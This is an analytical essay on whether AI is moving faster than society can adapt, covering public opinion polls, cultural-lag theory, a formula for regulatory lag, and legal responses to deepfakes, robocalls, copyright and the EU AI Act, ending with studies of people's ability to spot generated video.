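People can use a chatbot every day and still think AI is moving too fast, because they judge their own lives and society separately. In Quinnipiac's poll, 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but only 30% of workers were concerned that it might make their own job obsolete. YouGov has found that, on many subjects, Americans are more positive about their own lives than about other people's. This habit probably explains some of the pessimism about AI, and it likely affects answers to the pace question too, because that question is about the whole country or the whole technology.

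AI experts are much more hopeful than the public. When Pew surveyed both groups in 2024, 56% of AI experts and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years. But that question was about benefits, and some of the people building AI now agree with the public that it is moving too fast. Experts are better placed to judge how fast capabilities are growing, but they have no special knowledge of how well a school or an office is coping, and many of them earn their living from AI.

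The answer "too fast" seems to reflect both a real preference for a slower pace and a broader distrust of AI and the people in charge of it, but the polls don't show how much of each.

### Unease outside the United States

The British are worried too, especially about work. King's College London's *Public have more fear than hope on AI and future of work* (2026) found that seven in ten are worried about AI's economic impact, and six in ten think it will eliminate more jobs than it creates. ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI* reports that 48% would rather avoid AI and 24% think it is positive for humanity. Only 18% of Britons expect the companies developing AI to do so responsibly, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*.

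Australians were more evenly divided in 2024, when 52% thought the risks to society outweighed the benefits and 45% thought the opposite (Lowy Institute's *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence*). The British and Australian questions weren't about speed, and views on speed can't be inferred from the answers. The American polls show that people can think AI is moving too fast without expecting it to do more harm than good.

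### Can a poll show that the pace is harmful?

A poll can show what people have experienced and what they want, which matters in a democracy even when they are wrong about the facts. In the Fox News poll, 20% of voters said AI had personally harmed them, 26% said it had helped them, and 53% said it had not made much difference. But these answers don't show that the pace of AI caused the harm, because the same systems might have harmed people just as much if they had arrived more slowly. The voters have no way of knowing whether a slower pace would have spared them.

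Predictions are even weaker evidence. The 71% who expect fewer jobs over the next 20 years may be right, but their number doesn't make job losses more likely. Polls about AI's pace also don't measure how fast the technology is advancing. METR concluded that Anthropic had been improving its models about twice as fast as before, yet the public's answer was almost the same in September as in February.

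The pollsters also didn't specify what AI was moving too fast for. One person might mean that new models come out too often, another that an employer introduced AI without training anyone, and a third that Congress has not passed a law. Harari, Harris and Raskin claimed more specifically that cultures cannot safely absorb AI at this pace. Testing that claim requires finding out when a capability arrived and how long courts, schools or employers took to deal with it.

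## What does it mean for a technology to outrun society?

Long before computers, people complained that inventions changed faster than laws and customs. In *Social change with respect to culture and original nature* (1922), the American sociologist William Ogburn turned this complaint into something he could try to measure. He separated material culture, such as factories and machines, from "adaptive culture", the laws, customs and institutions that people use to live with material culture. Material culture usually changes first, and Ogburn called the delay before adaptive culture adjusts "cultural lag".

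Ogburn's main test was industrial accidents. He judged that by some point between 1850 and 1870, American industry was injuring enough workers to need a compensation system, but most states had nothing satisfactory until about 1915. Until then, an injured worker had to sue for negligence, and the employer could often avoid liability by arguing that the worker had accepted the risk or that another employee had caused the accident. In one New York study of 902 temporary disabilities, 397 workers got nothing. Ogburn put the lag at about half a century.

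He didn't think a lag was inevitable. People could in principle adapt before a technology arrived, but he thought this would take a very high degree of planning and prediction.

In their encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag*, Briggle and Mitcham object that adjusting to technology isn't simply a matter of "catching up", because people must also decide what a good society looks like. Ogburn's own example supports their objection. He could call compensation late only because he thought it unjust for workers to bear the whole cost of accidents, and someone who disagreed would have seen no lag.

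### Shock, entrenchment and slow law

Four later ideas resemble cultural lag, but each describes a different problem.

Alvin Toffler's *Future Shock* (1970) is about what rapid change does to individuals. Toffler compared future shock to the culture shock of a traveller abroad, except that the traveller can go home. Kirkus Reviews summed up the cause as "too much change in too short a time". Toffler called future shock a disease, though he admitted that no medical index listed it. The critic Ted Gioia's *In 1970, Alvin Toffler Predicted the Rise of Future Shock* argues that people rather than machines caused the upheavals of the 1960s. The same doubt about whether technology is the cause applies to polls about AI.

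In 1980, David Collingridge described a dilemma about timing. Early in a technology's life, people can still change its course but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, the technology is entrenched and change is expensive. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) distinguishes this from the pacing problem, the claim that legal institutions are structurally unable to keep up with technology. Gary Marchant, Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert used the phrase "the pacing problem" in the subtitle of a 2011 book, which papers on AI governance such as *The Moral Check* (2026) still cite. Collingridge's dilemma can arise even when a technology develops slowly, but the pacing problem arises only when technology changes faster than the law.

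In *Social Acceleration*, published in German in 2005, the German sociologist Hartmut Rosa described a cycle. Faster technology speeds up social change, which makes people feel short of time, so they want faster technology. On this view, institutions that speed up to match a technology may add to the acceleration.

Fake video can illustrate all five ideas. Cultural lag occurs when people keep treating video as proof after it has stopped being reliable. Someone who no longer knows what to believe may be suffering from future shock. Anyone who wanted to control text-to-video in 2022 faced Collingridge's dilemma, because only a few research teams had good systems, but nobody knew how much harm those systems would do. A legislature has a pacing problem if it takes two years to ban a kind of fake that changes every six months. A newsroom enters Rosa's circle if it buys faster detection software,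 then uses the time saved to publish sooner rather than to check more.

### How a society adapts

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from an AI capability without changing what the AI can do or who has access to it. Weakening a model or restricting access to it doesn't count. Bernardi and colleagues expect both to become less practical as training gets cheaper. The computing used to train GPT-3 in 2020 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more, and two years later a company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that.

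They divide adaptation into avoidance, defence and remedy. Suppose criminals use AI to write convincing emails that trick employees into giving up their passwords. A company can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend itself by training staff to spot the emails and limiting who can open sensitive files. As a remedy, it can reduce the damage from a break-in by planting false documents on its servers, so that a thief can't be sure which ones are real.

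To find and improve such measures, society has to repeat a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and judge which are worthwhile.
3. Put the chosen responses into practice and measure whether they work.

Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as society's capacity to carry out this cycle. Bengio and colleagues use the word more broadly to mean the ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. In this broader sense, backup power makes a hospital more resilient even if nobody there has learned anything new about AI.

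The cycle helps explain why some lags are so long. With smoking, most of the delay came in the third step, since governments took decades to act after people widely understood the harm. Better forecasts would not have saved much of that time. The cycle can also start before any harm occurs. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI that could find software flaws to become widely available. Ogburn thought this kind of planning would be needed to avoid a lag.

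### The argument, step by step

Those who say that AI is outrunning society need four premises:

1. AI capabilities change substantially within months.
2. Institutions take years to respond.
3. AI causes serious harm in the meantime.
4. The gap keeps growing, or some of the harm is irreversible.

Bengio and colleagues support the first two. They report that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. But this doesn't establish the other two. Without serious harm, a slow response might not matter much. And if the gap didn't grow and society could repair the harm, AI would be a harmful transition of the kind Ogburn described. That would still be a good reason to act sooner, but society would eventually catch up.

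The first premise is about capability, and a common objection is that a new capability changes little until people use it, which may take years. This is a good reply to predictions of sudden mass unemployment, but a weaker one to warnings about fraud or cyberattacks, because a few skilled criminals can do a lot of damage before most offices adopt the technology.

### How far behind would the rules be?

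Suppose a legislature writes rules to suit the best AI systems of the day, and the rules take effect after an adaptation lag of *L* months. If AI capability doubles every *d* months, the systems in use by then will exceed the ones the rules were written for by a factor of

2^(*L*/*d*)

The earlier estimates of how fast METR's time horizon doubles, seven months and four months, give these factors:

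| Adaptation lag | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 |
| 20 months | 7.2 | 32 |
| 36 months | 35 | 512 |

A lag of 20 months would be quick for a major law. With that lag, rules written in August 2025 for GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about three and a half hours, would take effect in April 2027. By then the leading models' horizon would have grown by a factor of 7.2, to about 26 hours, if it doubled every seven months, or to 114 hours, nearly three working weeks, if it doubled every four. To keep growth during the lag to a factor of 7.2 with the faster doubling, the legislature would have to cut the lag to about 11 months.

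Under the same formula, if the lag and the doubling time stay constant, the gap grows in hours but the factor doesn't change. Suppose the rules suit systems with a one-hour horizon while the best systems have reached 32 hours. Four months later, updated rules suit two-hour systems and the best systems have reached 64 hours. The difference has grown from 31 hours to 62, but the best systems are still 32 times ahead. The factor grows only if institutions get slower or AI progress speeds up. There is some evidence that AI progress has sped up since 2024, but it comes from measures with serious flaws.

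More importantly, the time horizon doesn't measure harm. A system that can work on software for 32 hours isn't 32 times as dangerous as one that can work for an hour, and making a convincing fake of a politician may not require a long task. Harm may barely change while the time horizon doubles several times, then jump when a system becomes good enough for a particular crime.

A good rule also doesn't need rewriting for every model. A ban on using fake video to defraud people applies to both a four-second clip and a four-minute one, so the factor of 32 may not matter to it.

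Some rules go out of date quickly. Bengio and colleagues give the example of rules that impose extra duties on developers according to how much computing power they use to train a model. Developers have since found that they can also make a model more capable by letting it use more computing power when it answers. A model can therefore stay under a training threshold and still be more capable than the rule's drafters expected. The measure they chose no longer tracked capability well, and passing the same rule faster would not have fixed that.

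### Does a new capability need a new law?

The best objection to the claim that institutions take years to respond is that much of the necessary law already exists. A technology-neutral law prohibits a harm without naming the tool, so it applies to new tools as soon as they appear. Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that the long-standing rules on fraud, contracts, injuries and crime work this way, and that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general".

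Dickinson also argues that hurried laws can make the lag worse. Legislators have to guess where a technology is going, and large companies help shape the rules meant to constrain them. The procedures for changing an existing rule can be so burdensome that American agencies avoid them, so a narrow rule can stay in force long after the technology has changed.

A 2007 classification by the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses helps test this argument. She sorted the legal problems that new technology creates into four types: a new activity may need a new rule, it may be unclear how an existing rule applies, a rule may cover too much or too little, or a rule may have lost its purpose. Dickinson's argument is strongest when it is unclear how an existing rule applies, because courts can often settle that. But if no rule covers a harmful activity, a court may have nothing to apply.

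Ogburn's example of factory workers is a problem for Dickinson's view because it shows that existing law can apply to a new technology without dealing with it adequately. The common law of negligence was general and covered factories from the start, so there was no gap in the law. Yet it left many injured workers without compensation for decades.

AI could produce similar failures. Bengio and colleagues note that it can be hard to trace harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility may be spread among the model's developer, the company that built an application on it, and the user. A victim may have a right to compensation but no practical way to get it. Technology-neutral law should work well when someone uses AI to commit fraud, but it is less likely to work when the harm is widespread and no single person clearly caused it.

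### Could institutions use AI to keep up?

If AI also speeds up the work of governments and defenders, the lag might shrink along with the doubling time. Cybersecurity is the most promising case. Bernardi and colleagues suggest giving defenders the most advanced systems so they could find and repair flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker, widely available systems.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) predicts that governments will find AI attractive partly because it could process information continuously and put new regulations into effect almost instantly. But drafting and paperwork cause only part of the delay. Negotiation is slow because people disagree about what they want, and using AI to write a bill faster doesn't settle the disagreement.

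Moving that fast also has risks. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI could make the law so complicated that people would need AI to understand it, and that politicians would ask AI which laws to pass and what existing ones mean. A government that relied on AI in this way might have a very short lag by the formula above and still leave its citizens with less control over the technology.

AI will probably shorten some lags, especially for technical repairs that a computer can test. But Bengio and colleagues consider it uncertain whether defenders will gain more than attackers, and they found little evidence on how well most measures for building resilience work against AI risks.

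### Haven't people always adapted?

Many fears about new technology turn out to be exaggerated. Dickinson describes a recurring cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it, citing the printing press, elevators and comic books among his examples. This is a fair challenge to the premise that AI causes serious harm before institutions respond.

With AI, though, some of the harm has already happened. Bengio and colleagues consider it well documented that people use AI for scams, blackmail and sexual images of people who haven't consented, but they say there is still limited systematic data on how common and severe these harms are. So AI has seriously harmed some people, but we don't know whether the total harm is large enough to support a claim about society as a whole.

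Real dangers have often shrunk in the past. In Britain, pedestrian collisions and smoking both rose and then fell. Bernardi and colleagues attribute part of the fall in pedestrian deaths to speed limits, safety campaigns and greater caution by pedestrians. *Social Change*, an analysis of Ogburn's theory, describes compulsory schooling, juvenile courts and child labour laws as later adjustments to problems that industrial life had created for families.

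These cases don't show that the delay was harmless. Ogburn cited an estimate that industrial accidents killed 28,000 workers in the United States in 1917, and compensation laws couldn't undo those deaths. History is better evidence against the premise that the gap keeps growing or that the harm is irreversible, because societies did eventually catch up. But past recoveries provide little evidence about a harm that leaves no chance to recover.

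Releasing an AI model can be irreversible. Once a developer lets people download a model's weights, it can't recall them the way a car maker recalls cars with bad brakes, because determined users will keep their copies even if websites take the file down. The release may still be worthwhile, since outsiders can study and improve the model, and any harm it causes may be reversible. But if the model turns out to be dangerous, society will have to rely on adapting to it.

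Bernardi and colleagues suggest that some damage could become harder to repair the longer it continues. If AI put many people out of work at once, the resulting anger and instability could make it harder for governments to respond than if they had acted when the first jobs disappeared. This is plausible, but no one has observed it yet.

### Would slower progress be enough?

Kulveit and colleagues argue that society could lose control of its future even if AI improved gradually. They reason that economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on them. Workers have received a fairly steady 60% or so of American national income for more than a century, and they spend much of it on things they want. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives even autocrats some reason to keep the population on their side.

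If AI did most of that work, people would lose this leverage. A government funded by taxes from AI companies might, like one funded by oil revenue, have less need to please its citizens. This could happen without anyone planning it, because companies that kept people in charge would lose business to companies that didn't, and countries would face similar pressure from their rivals.

People also could not safely rely on one institution to correct another. For example, a government might replace lost wages with payments to everyone, but citizens would then depend for their income on a state that no longer depended on their taxes.

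This is a serious objection to treating the gap in speed as the whole problem. Slower progress would give institutions more time, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to replace people, and the institutions might weaken in the meantime. In the formula, *L* could become infinite, meaning that no working response would ever come.

However, Kulveit and colleagues also think speed makes things worse. They note that societies learned only slowly and painfully to cope with spam and social media addiction, and that AI could create new versions of these problems before people learn to recognise them. Slower progress would allow more rounds of adaptation. Their scenario is also speculative, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such accounts for assuming uninterrupted technological progress. I think Kulveit and colleagues show that a slow pace wouldn't guarantee safety, but not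 that pace is unimportant.

### What would falling behind look like?

The most direct evidence would be a series of adaptation lags for similar capabilities, such as cloned voices, then fake photographs, then fake video. Researchers would need to know when each capability arrived and when a response to it began to work. If the lags got longer, society would be falling behind. If they got shorter, society would be learning, but it would still be falling behind if they shrank more slowly than AI's doubling time.

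Harm per use would be another good measure, because total harm from AI can rise just because more people use it, as road deaths can rise when more people drive. If fraud losses per AI user kept rising after banks and police had responded, the response would not be working. A rise followed by a lasting fall would look more like the history of smoking or road safety.

To detect irreversible harm, researchers could look for damage that remains after its cause has gone, such as a shortage of experienced people in a profession that stopped training beginners ten years earlier. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a slow loss of control and suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the proportion of major corporate decisions that AI mostly makes, the complexity of legislation, and how much influence voters still have. None of these measures would be conclusive alone. Legislation, for instance,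 can become more complex for reasons unrelated to AI.

Bengio and colleagues say that a lack of incident reporting makes it hard to judge how well current safety practices work. Better reporting would raise the number of recorded incidents, so a sudden increase might not mean that incidents had become more common.

Counting new laws is an easy but poor way to measure how well society adapts. Members of the US Congress proposed more than 150 bills on AI in 2023 and 2024, according to a tracker that Dickinson cites, but a bill protects nobody unless it becomes law. Even a law that passes may have little effect. After New York passed a law on employers' liability, insurers there still paid out on only one reported injury in eight.

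## Has the law kept up?

The law has responded to AI quickly in some cases and slowly in others. The US Federal Communications Commission took 18 days to respond to a fake recording of President Biden in January 2024. The European Union proposed its Artificial Intelligence Act in April 2021, and some of the Act's main duties won't apply until August 2028.

The table lists the main cases. Each lag is the time from the event that prompted a rule, or the arrival of the capability it covers, to the day the rule first became binding on anyone. The EU's rules for high-risk systems had no single starting event, so their lag is counted from the proposal. A rule can be binding without being effective, so the true adaptation lags are at least this long.

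| Event | Response | First bound anyone | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake Biden calls, 21 January 2024 | US ruling on AI voices in robocalls | 8 February 2024 | 0.6 |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | China's deep-synthesis rules, issued five days earlier | 10 January 2023 | 1.4 |
| Fake Kamala Harris advert, July 2024 | California's ban on deceptive election fakes | 17 September 2024 (mostly blocked on 2 October) | 1.7 |
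| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | China's rules on generative AI | 15 August 2023 | 8.5 |
| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | EU ban on AI tools for fake intimate images | 2 December 2026 | 11 |
| Fake explicit images of Taylor Swift, January 2024 | US TAKE IT DOWN Act, ban on publishing | 19 May 2025 | 16 |
| First deepfake pornography, late 2017 | Virginia's ban on sharing it | 1 July 2019 | About 19 |
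| Fake explicit images of Taylor Swift, January 2024 | US TAKE IT DOWN Act, platforms' duty to remove | 19 May 2026 | 28 |
| Sora preview, 15 February 2024 | EU duty to mark AI output, new systems | 2 August 2026 | 30 |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | EU duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| Sora preview, 15 February 2024 | EU duty to mark AI output, older systems | 2 December 2026 | 34 |
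| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | EU fines for general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | 44 |
| EU proposal, April 2021 | EU duties for high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| EU proposal, April 2021 | EU duties for high-risk AI in products | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

### Was the robocall ruling really that fast?

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, likely Democratic voters received 9,581 automated calls in which a voice like Biden's told them to save their vote for November. The FCC's *In the Matter of Steve Kramer* (2024) says that political consultant Steve Kramer wrote the script and had an acquaintance make the voice with commercial software for $150.

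The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telephone services, responded with *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024). A 1991 law already required callers to get a person's consent before using "an artificial or prerecorded voice". The ruling confirmed that a cloned voice counts as artificial, because nobody is speaking the words, and it took effect the day it was released.

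The FCC had done most of its work on voice cloning before Kramer made his calls. It had opened an inquiry 66 days earlier and had already suggested that the 1991 law covered the practice. Five days before the calls, 26 state attorneys general urged it to treat any AI-generated voice as artificial. Nobody who commented on the question opposed that reading. One commissioner also cited reports from March 2023 of scammers cloning the voices of people's relatives. The FCC's response came 11 months after those reports.

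The ruling also changed less than the FCC suggested when it announced that it had made AI-generated voices in robocalls illegal. They remain legal if the caller follows the rules on consent and disclosure, as the law firm Wiley pointed out in *FCC Extends Regulatory Reach Over AI* (2024).

The FCC fined Kramer $6 million that September, or about $626 a call, under a 2009 law against false caller ID. He had made the calls appear to come from a former chair of the state Democratic Party, which would have been illegal whatever voice he used. Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, agreed to pay another $1 million, according to WBUR's *Company that sent AI calls mimicking Biden's voice to N.H. voters* (2024).

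New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025). He admitted creating the calls, but a jury cleared him of every charge in June 2025 (New Hampshire Public Radio, *Political operative who admitted to creating fake Biden robocalls found not guilty*, 2025). His lawyers argued that the national party had not sanctioned the primary, that Biden was not a declared candidate in it, and that the recording never gave Kramer's name. Juries don't explain their verdicts, so we can't tell which argument worked, if any did. But existing law dealt with the false phone number much more easily than with the false voice.

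### China's rules came first

China issued its deep-synthesis rules on 25 November 2022, five days before ChatGPT's release, and they took effect the following January. They cover AI-generated text, voices, faces and video. Providers must label output that could mislead the public, and anyone who edits another person's face or voice needs that person's consent.

China published draft rules in January 2022, when good text-to-video models existed only in laboratories, if at all. So a government can write rules for a capability before most people have heard of it. But the regulators were also responding to older face-swapping apps, so they didn't have to predict ChatGPT.

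Despite its early start, China had to add rules for generative AI in August 2023 and more detailed labelling requirements in September 2025. Its internet regulator can issue rules without parliamentary debate, and it uses them to control political speech as well as fraud. To move as fast, a democracy would have to give up some of the debate that slows its lawmaking.

### Why Europe's main rules are late

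The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk. EBX News' *The European Artificial Intelligence Act comes into force* (2024) describes the original plan. The Act imposes no duties on spam filters and similar systems. Chatbots must make clear that they are machines. High-risk systems, such as software that helps decide who gets a job or a loan, need good data, documentation and human oversight. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring.

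The EU's proposed AI Act was 19 months old when ChatGPT appeared, and it had no separate rules for general-purpose models. Legislators added those rules during the negotiations. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties start in stages. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, but the European Commission could not fine them until August 2026.

Most of the duties for high-risk AI were due to take effect in August 2026, and those for AI built into products a year later. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the first group by 16 months and the second by 12. The main reasons it gives are that the technical standards companies were supposed to follow were not ready and that member states had been slow to set up supervisory authorities.

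Those states had until 2 August 2025 to appoint the authorities. In December 2026, Austria, Belgium and Croatia still hadn't, and 11 other countries had made only temporary appointments, according to a Politico report summarised in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The EU then used the delay as a reason to extend the companies' deadline.

In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 European firms, including Airbus and ASML, had also called for a two-year pause. It's hard to say how much this mattered, because without standards, many companies would have struggled to comply whether or not anyone had lobbied.

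The postponement will still matter after the duties begin, because a high-risk system already on the market by then doesn't have to comply unless its design changes significantly. Under the European Union's new wording, a company that has lawfully sold a single unit by then can keep selling the same model under the old terms. The delay gives companies 16 more months to release hiring or credit software that is exempt from the start. AI products change often, so many will probably lose the exemption when their makers update them. Systems intended for public authorities must comply regardless, but only by August 2030, more than nine years after the law was proposed.

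### A marking rule that missed Sora

The Act also requires developers of generative AI to put a machine-readable provenance mark on their output. Unlike the high-risk duties, this rule is already in force. It has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date, and since 2 December 2026 to older ones (Lewis Silkin, *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light*, 2026). The Omnibus allowed the extra four months so that developers could adapt without disrupting the market.

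OpenAI finished shutting down Sora ten weeks before the duty to mark AI-generated videos applied to older systems. OpenAI had marked Sora's videos anyway, so the lack of a rule may have done little harm in this case.

The machine-readable mark may be invisible to viewers. Since August, people must also disclose openly that a realistic fake is artificial, according to RMF24's *Unia zaostrza przepisy o AI. Koniec z intymnymi deepfake'ami*. Breaking either rule can cost up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Developers don't have to mark material made before August 2026, so several years of AI video will stay unmarked unless someone marks it voluntarily.

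### Nine years of fake nudes

Apps that generate fake nude images of real people have been spreading since 2017, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), and users have downloaded apps for making fake pornography hundreds of millions of times. American states acted first. Virginia extended its law on intimate images to cover fakes in 2019, and IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) says that almost every state now has criminal rules on deepfakes. But the rules differ from state to state, and images cross state lines easily.

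In 2025 Congress passed a national law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Starts Enforcing the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, if the publication causes harm or is meant to. The National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) says this applies equally to real and AI-generated images.

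Platforms had a year to prepare for the second part of the Act. Since 19 May 2026, they have had to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request, along with any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) enforces this duty. Shortly before the deadline, its chairman sent reminders to 15 companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. Each violation can cost a platform up to $53,088.

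The removal duty helps only after someone has published the image and the victim has found it. Civil liberties groups have also warned that platforms rushing to avoid a fine will take down lawful material. Europe's newer ban targets the tools instead. Sergey Lagodinsky, one of the members of the European Parliament behind the ban, told Entrevue that he had decided to "tackle the technology behind it" rather than reprimand platforms.

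Since 2 December 2026, nobody in the EU may sell or offer an AI system intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) confirms the date. Under the European Union's text, the ban also applies to general image generators if users can predictably and repeatedly get such images from them and the provider hasn't taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Users who deliberately make the images also break the law.

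This ban came 11 months after January 2026, when Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, was producing sexualised images of real people, and nine years after the first apps. The longer figure is closer to what the victims experienced, because they were suffering the same harm well before Grok made it famous. The EU could have included a ban in the original Act in 2024 but didn't.

On the first day of the ban, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta how they were keeping such apps off their services. But nine of the ten most popular sites for digitally undressing people were still accessible in the EU that day, according to research by the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, cited by UA.News. One day is too little time to judge the law, and some of these sites may be run from countries where European fines of up to €35 million, or 7% of turnover, are hard to collect. The ban should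 have more effect on large companies with European customers.

### Copyright

Copyright law needed no new statute to cover AI video, and the industries that rely on it can afford lawyers. It has quickly changed what AI companies offer, but whether those companies broke the law is taking longer to settle.

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025 with an opt-out policy, which let users generate characters owned by film and game companies unless the owners objected. Copyright law normally requires anyone who wants to copy a work to ask first. Users filled the app with famous cartoon characters, and on 3 October Sam Altman promised owners more control, closer to an opt-in system. Three days later, the Motion Picture Association, which represents the big Hollywood studios, said that preventing infringement was OpenAI's job, not the studios'. By December, Disney had agreed to license its characters,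 but the deal collapsed when OpenAI closed Sora.

Much the same happened with Seedance 2.0 in February 2026. Within days of its launch, the association accused ByteDance of using American works without permission on a massive scale, and Disney sent a legal demand to stop. ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. Both companies changed course within days, long before any court could rule, which suggests that a credible threat of a lawsuit can work faster than regulation. Neither change settled whether the companies had been entitled to train on the films.

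The courts have made slower progress on that question. The main American rulings on generative AI came in June 2025, 31 months after ChatGPT's release, and concerned books. Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic's training on books it had bought was fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission, but that keeping a library of pirated books was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta in a similar case, but he thought training without permission would often be illegal because a flood of AI-written books could ruin the market for the originals.

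European courts also disagreed with each other. In November 2025, the High Court in London found that an image generator's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. A week later, a court in Munich found that song lyrics memorised by OpenAI's models did count as copies.

None of these cases was about video. Hollywood has a stronger argument about video in one respect, because it can point to recognisable characters in the output instead of relying on what happened during training. Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax on that basis in September 2025. Ten months later, MiniMax released H3 as an open model, so even a ruling against the company couldn't recall copies already downloaded.

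### What makes a legal response fast?

The FCC could act in 18 days because Congress had passed the law it needed 33 years earlier, and nobody opposed the FCC's reading of it. The judges in the copyright cases had even older law to apply, but they took far longer because billions of dollars depended on how they read fair use. An old law saves time only if people agree on what it means, since otherwise the argument moves from the legislature to the courts, which are no quicker. Dickinson's case for relying on general laws is therefore much stronger for fraud than for copyright.

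Having a narrow harm to target seems to matter at least as much, and the Omnibus allows an unusually good comparison. In it, the same legislators brought in the ban on fake intimate images with less than five months' notice and gave makers of high-risk systems at least another year to comply. So the general slowness of EU institutions can't explain the difference. The ban covers one kind of material that hardly anyone defends, and companies can comply by blocking it. The high-risk duties apply to everything from hiring software to medical devices and depend on detailed standards that other organisations have to write.

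The ban was also quick because the EU was already revising the Act when the Grok scandal broke, and legislators could add a clause to the bill. California did something similar in 2024, when a bill on election fakes was already before the legislature. If a harm becomes widely known a month after such a bill passes, it may be years before another bill can address it.

Lawmakers seem to respond to deepfakes once the victims are well known. Private individuals, mostly women, had complained about fake nudes for years before the United States had a national law or the EU had a ban. Lawmakers acted after fakes of Taylor Swift and of politicians made the news. In 2026, Agora listed fifty members of the European Parliament who appeared in pornographic fakes, so some of the people voting on the ban were victims themselves.

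Lobbying is the hardest influence to measure because it can speed up a law as well as delay it. Mondaq's *May 19 Deadline For TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* (2026) notes that the act had the First Lady's backing and overwhelming support from both parties. Only two members of the House voted against it. Weak opposition and a narrow harm usually occur together, so their effects can't be separated with so few cases.

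Law has kept up best with harms that are specific, shocking and easy to blame on someone, and worst with harms like unfair hiring software, where an applicant may never find out that an AI system rejected her. If AI's most serious effects turn out to be of the second kind, the fast cases at the top of the table are a poor guide to how the law will handle them.

### Did any of the delay improve the rules?

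Taking longer clearly helped in one case, the EU's AI Act. If the EU had passed it within a year and a half, the Act would have had no separate duties for the models behind ChatGPT, and the EU would have had to start amending it almost at once. Even with the extra time, the Act relies on a kind of threshold that is already out of date. It presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

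California shows the danger of legislating too quickly. In July 2024, a parody advert with a cloned voice of Kamala Harris spread online, and Governor Gavin Newsom promised to outlaw such adverts. He signed a ban on deceptive election fakes on 17 September. A federal judge blocked most of it 15 days later because it restricted too much protected speech, including parody. Most of the law was therefore not in force for that year's election, which a narrower law would also have missed if it had taken another six months.

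Reopening a law can also weaken it. From February 2025, the EU's AI Act required companies to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it. Under the Omnibus, companies must support their staff's learning but needn't guarantee any particular level of knowledge. The EU justifies the change by pointing to the burden on small firms. That may be fair, but the change came 17 months after the original duty took effect, which is little time to find out whether it was working.

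The ban on fake intimate images took effect while the Commission's guidelines on how to apply it were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027. Companies can tolerate a few weeks of uncertainty about a ban whose purpose is obvious. Uncertainty about the high-risk duties would have been much harder for them to handle, which is the best argument for postponing those duties. By December 2027, it should be clear whether the extra time has led to good standards or just to another request for more time.

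## Can people and platforms still tell real video from generated video?

In three recent experiments, people correctly distinguished generated clips from real ones 62% to 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Detection software can do far better, or no better than guessing, depending largely on its training clips. Reliable provenance marks would make much of this guessing unnecessary, but social platforms often lose or ignore them.

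### How good are people at it?

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 study in which 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips of everyday scenes. Half were real, and half were generated by Sora 2, Veo 3 or Midjourney. On average, participants correctly identified 62.5% of the clips as real or generated, or about 11 of the 18.

*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026) tested people on a type of clip that matters more for disinformation: one person speaking in an interview, an official statement or a video blog. About 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, watched silent five-second clips. They recognised only 52.6% of the fakes, which came from seven recent generators. The researchers call this barely above chance.

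The volunteers did better than guessing. They called 53% of the fakes fake, but only 24% of the real clips, while someone guessing would have called both fake equally often. Averaged over real and fake clips, the volunteers were right 64% of the time.

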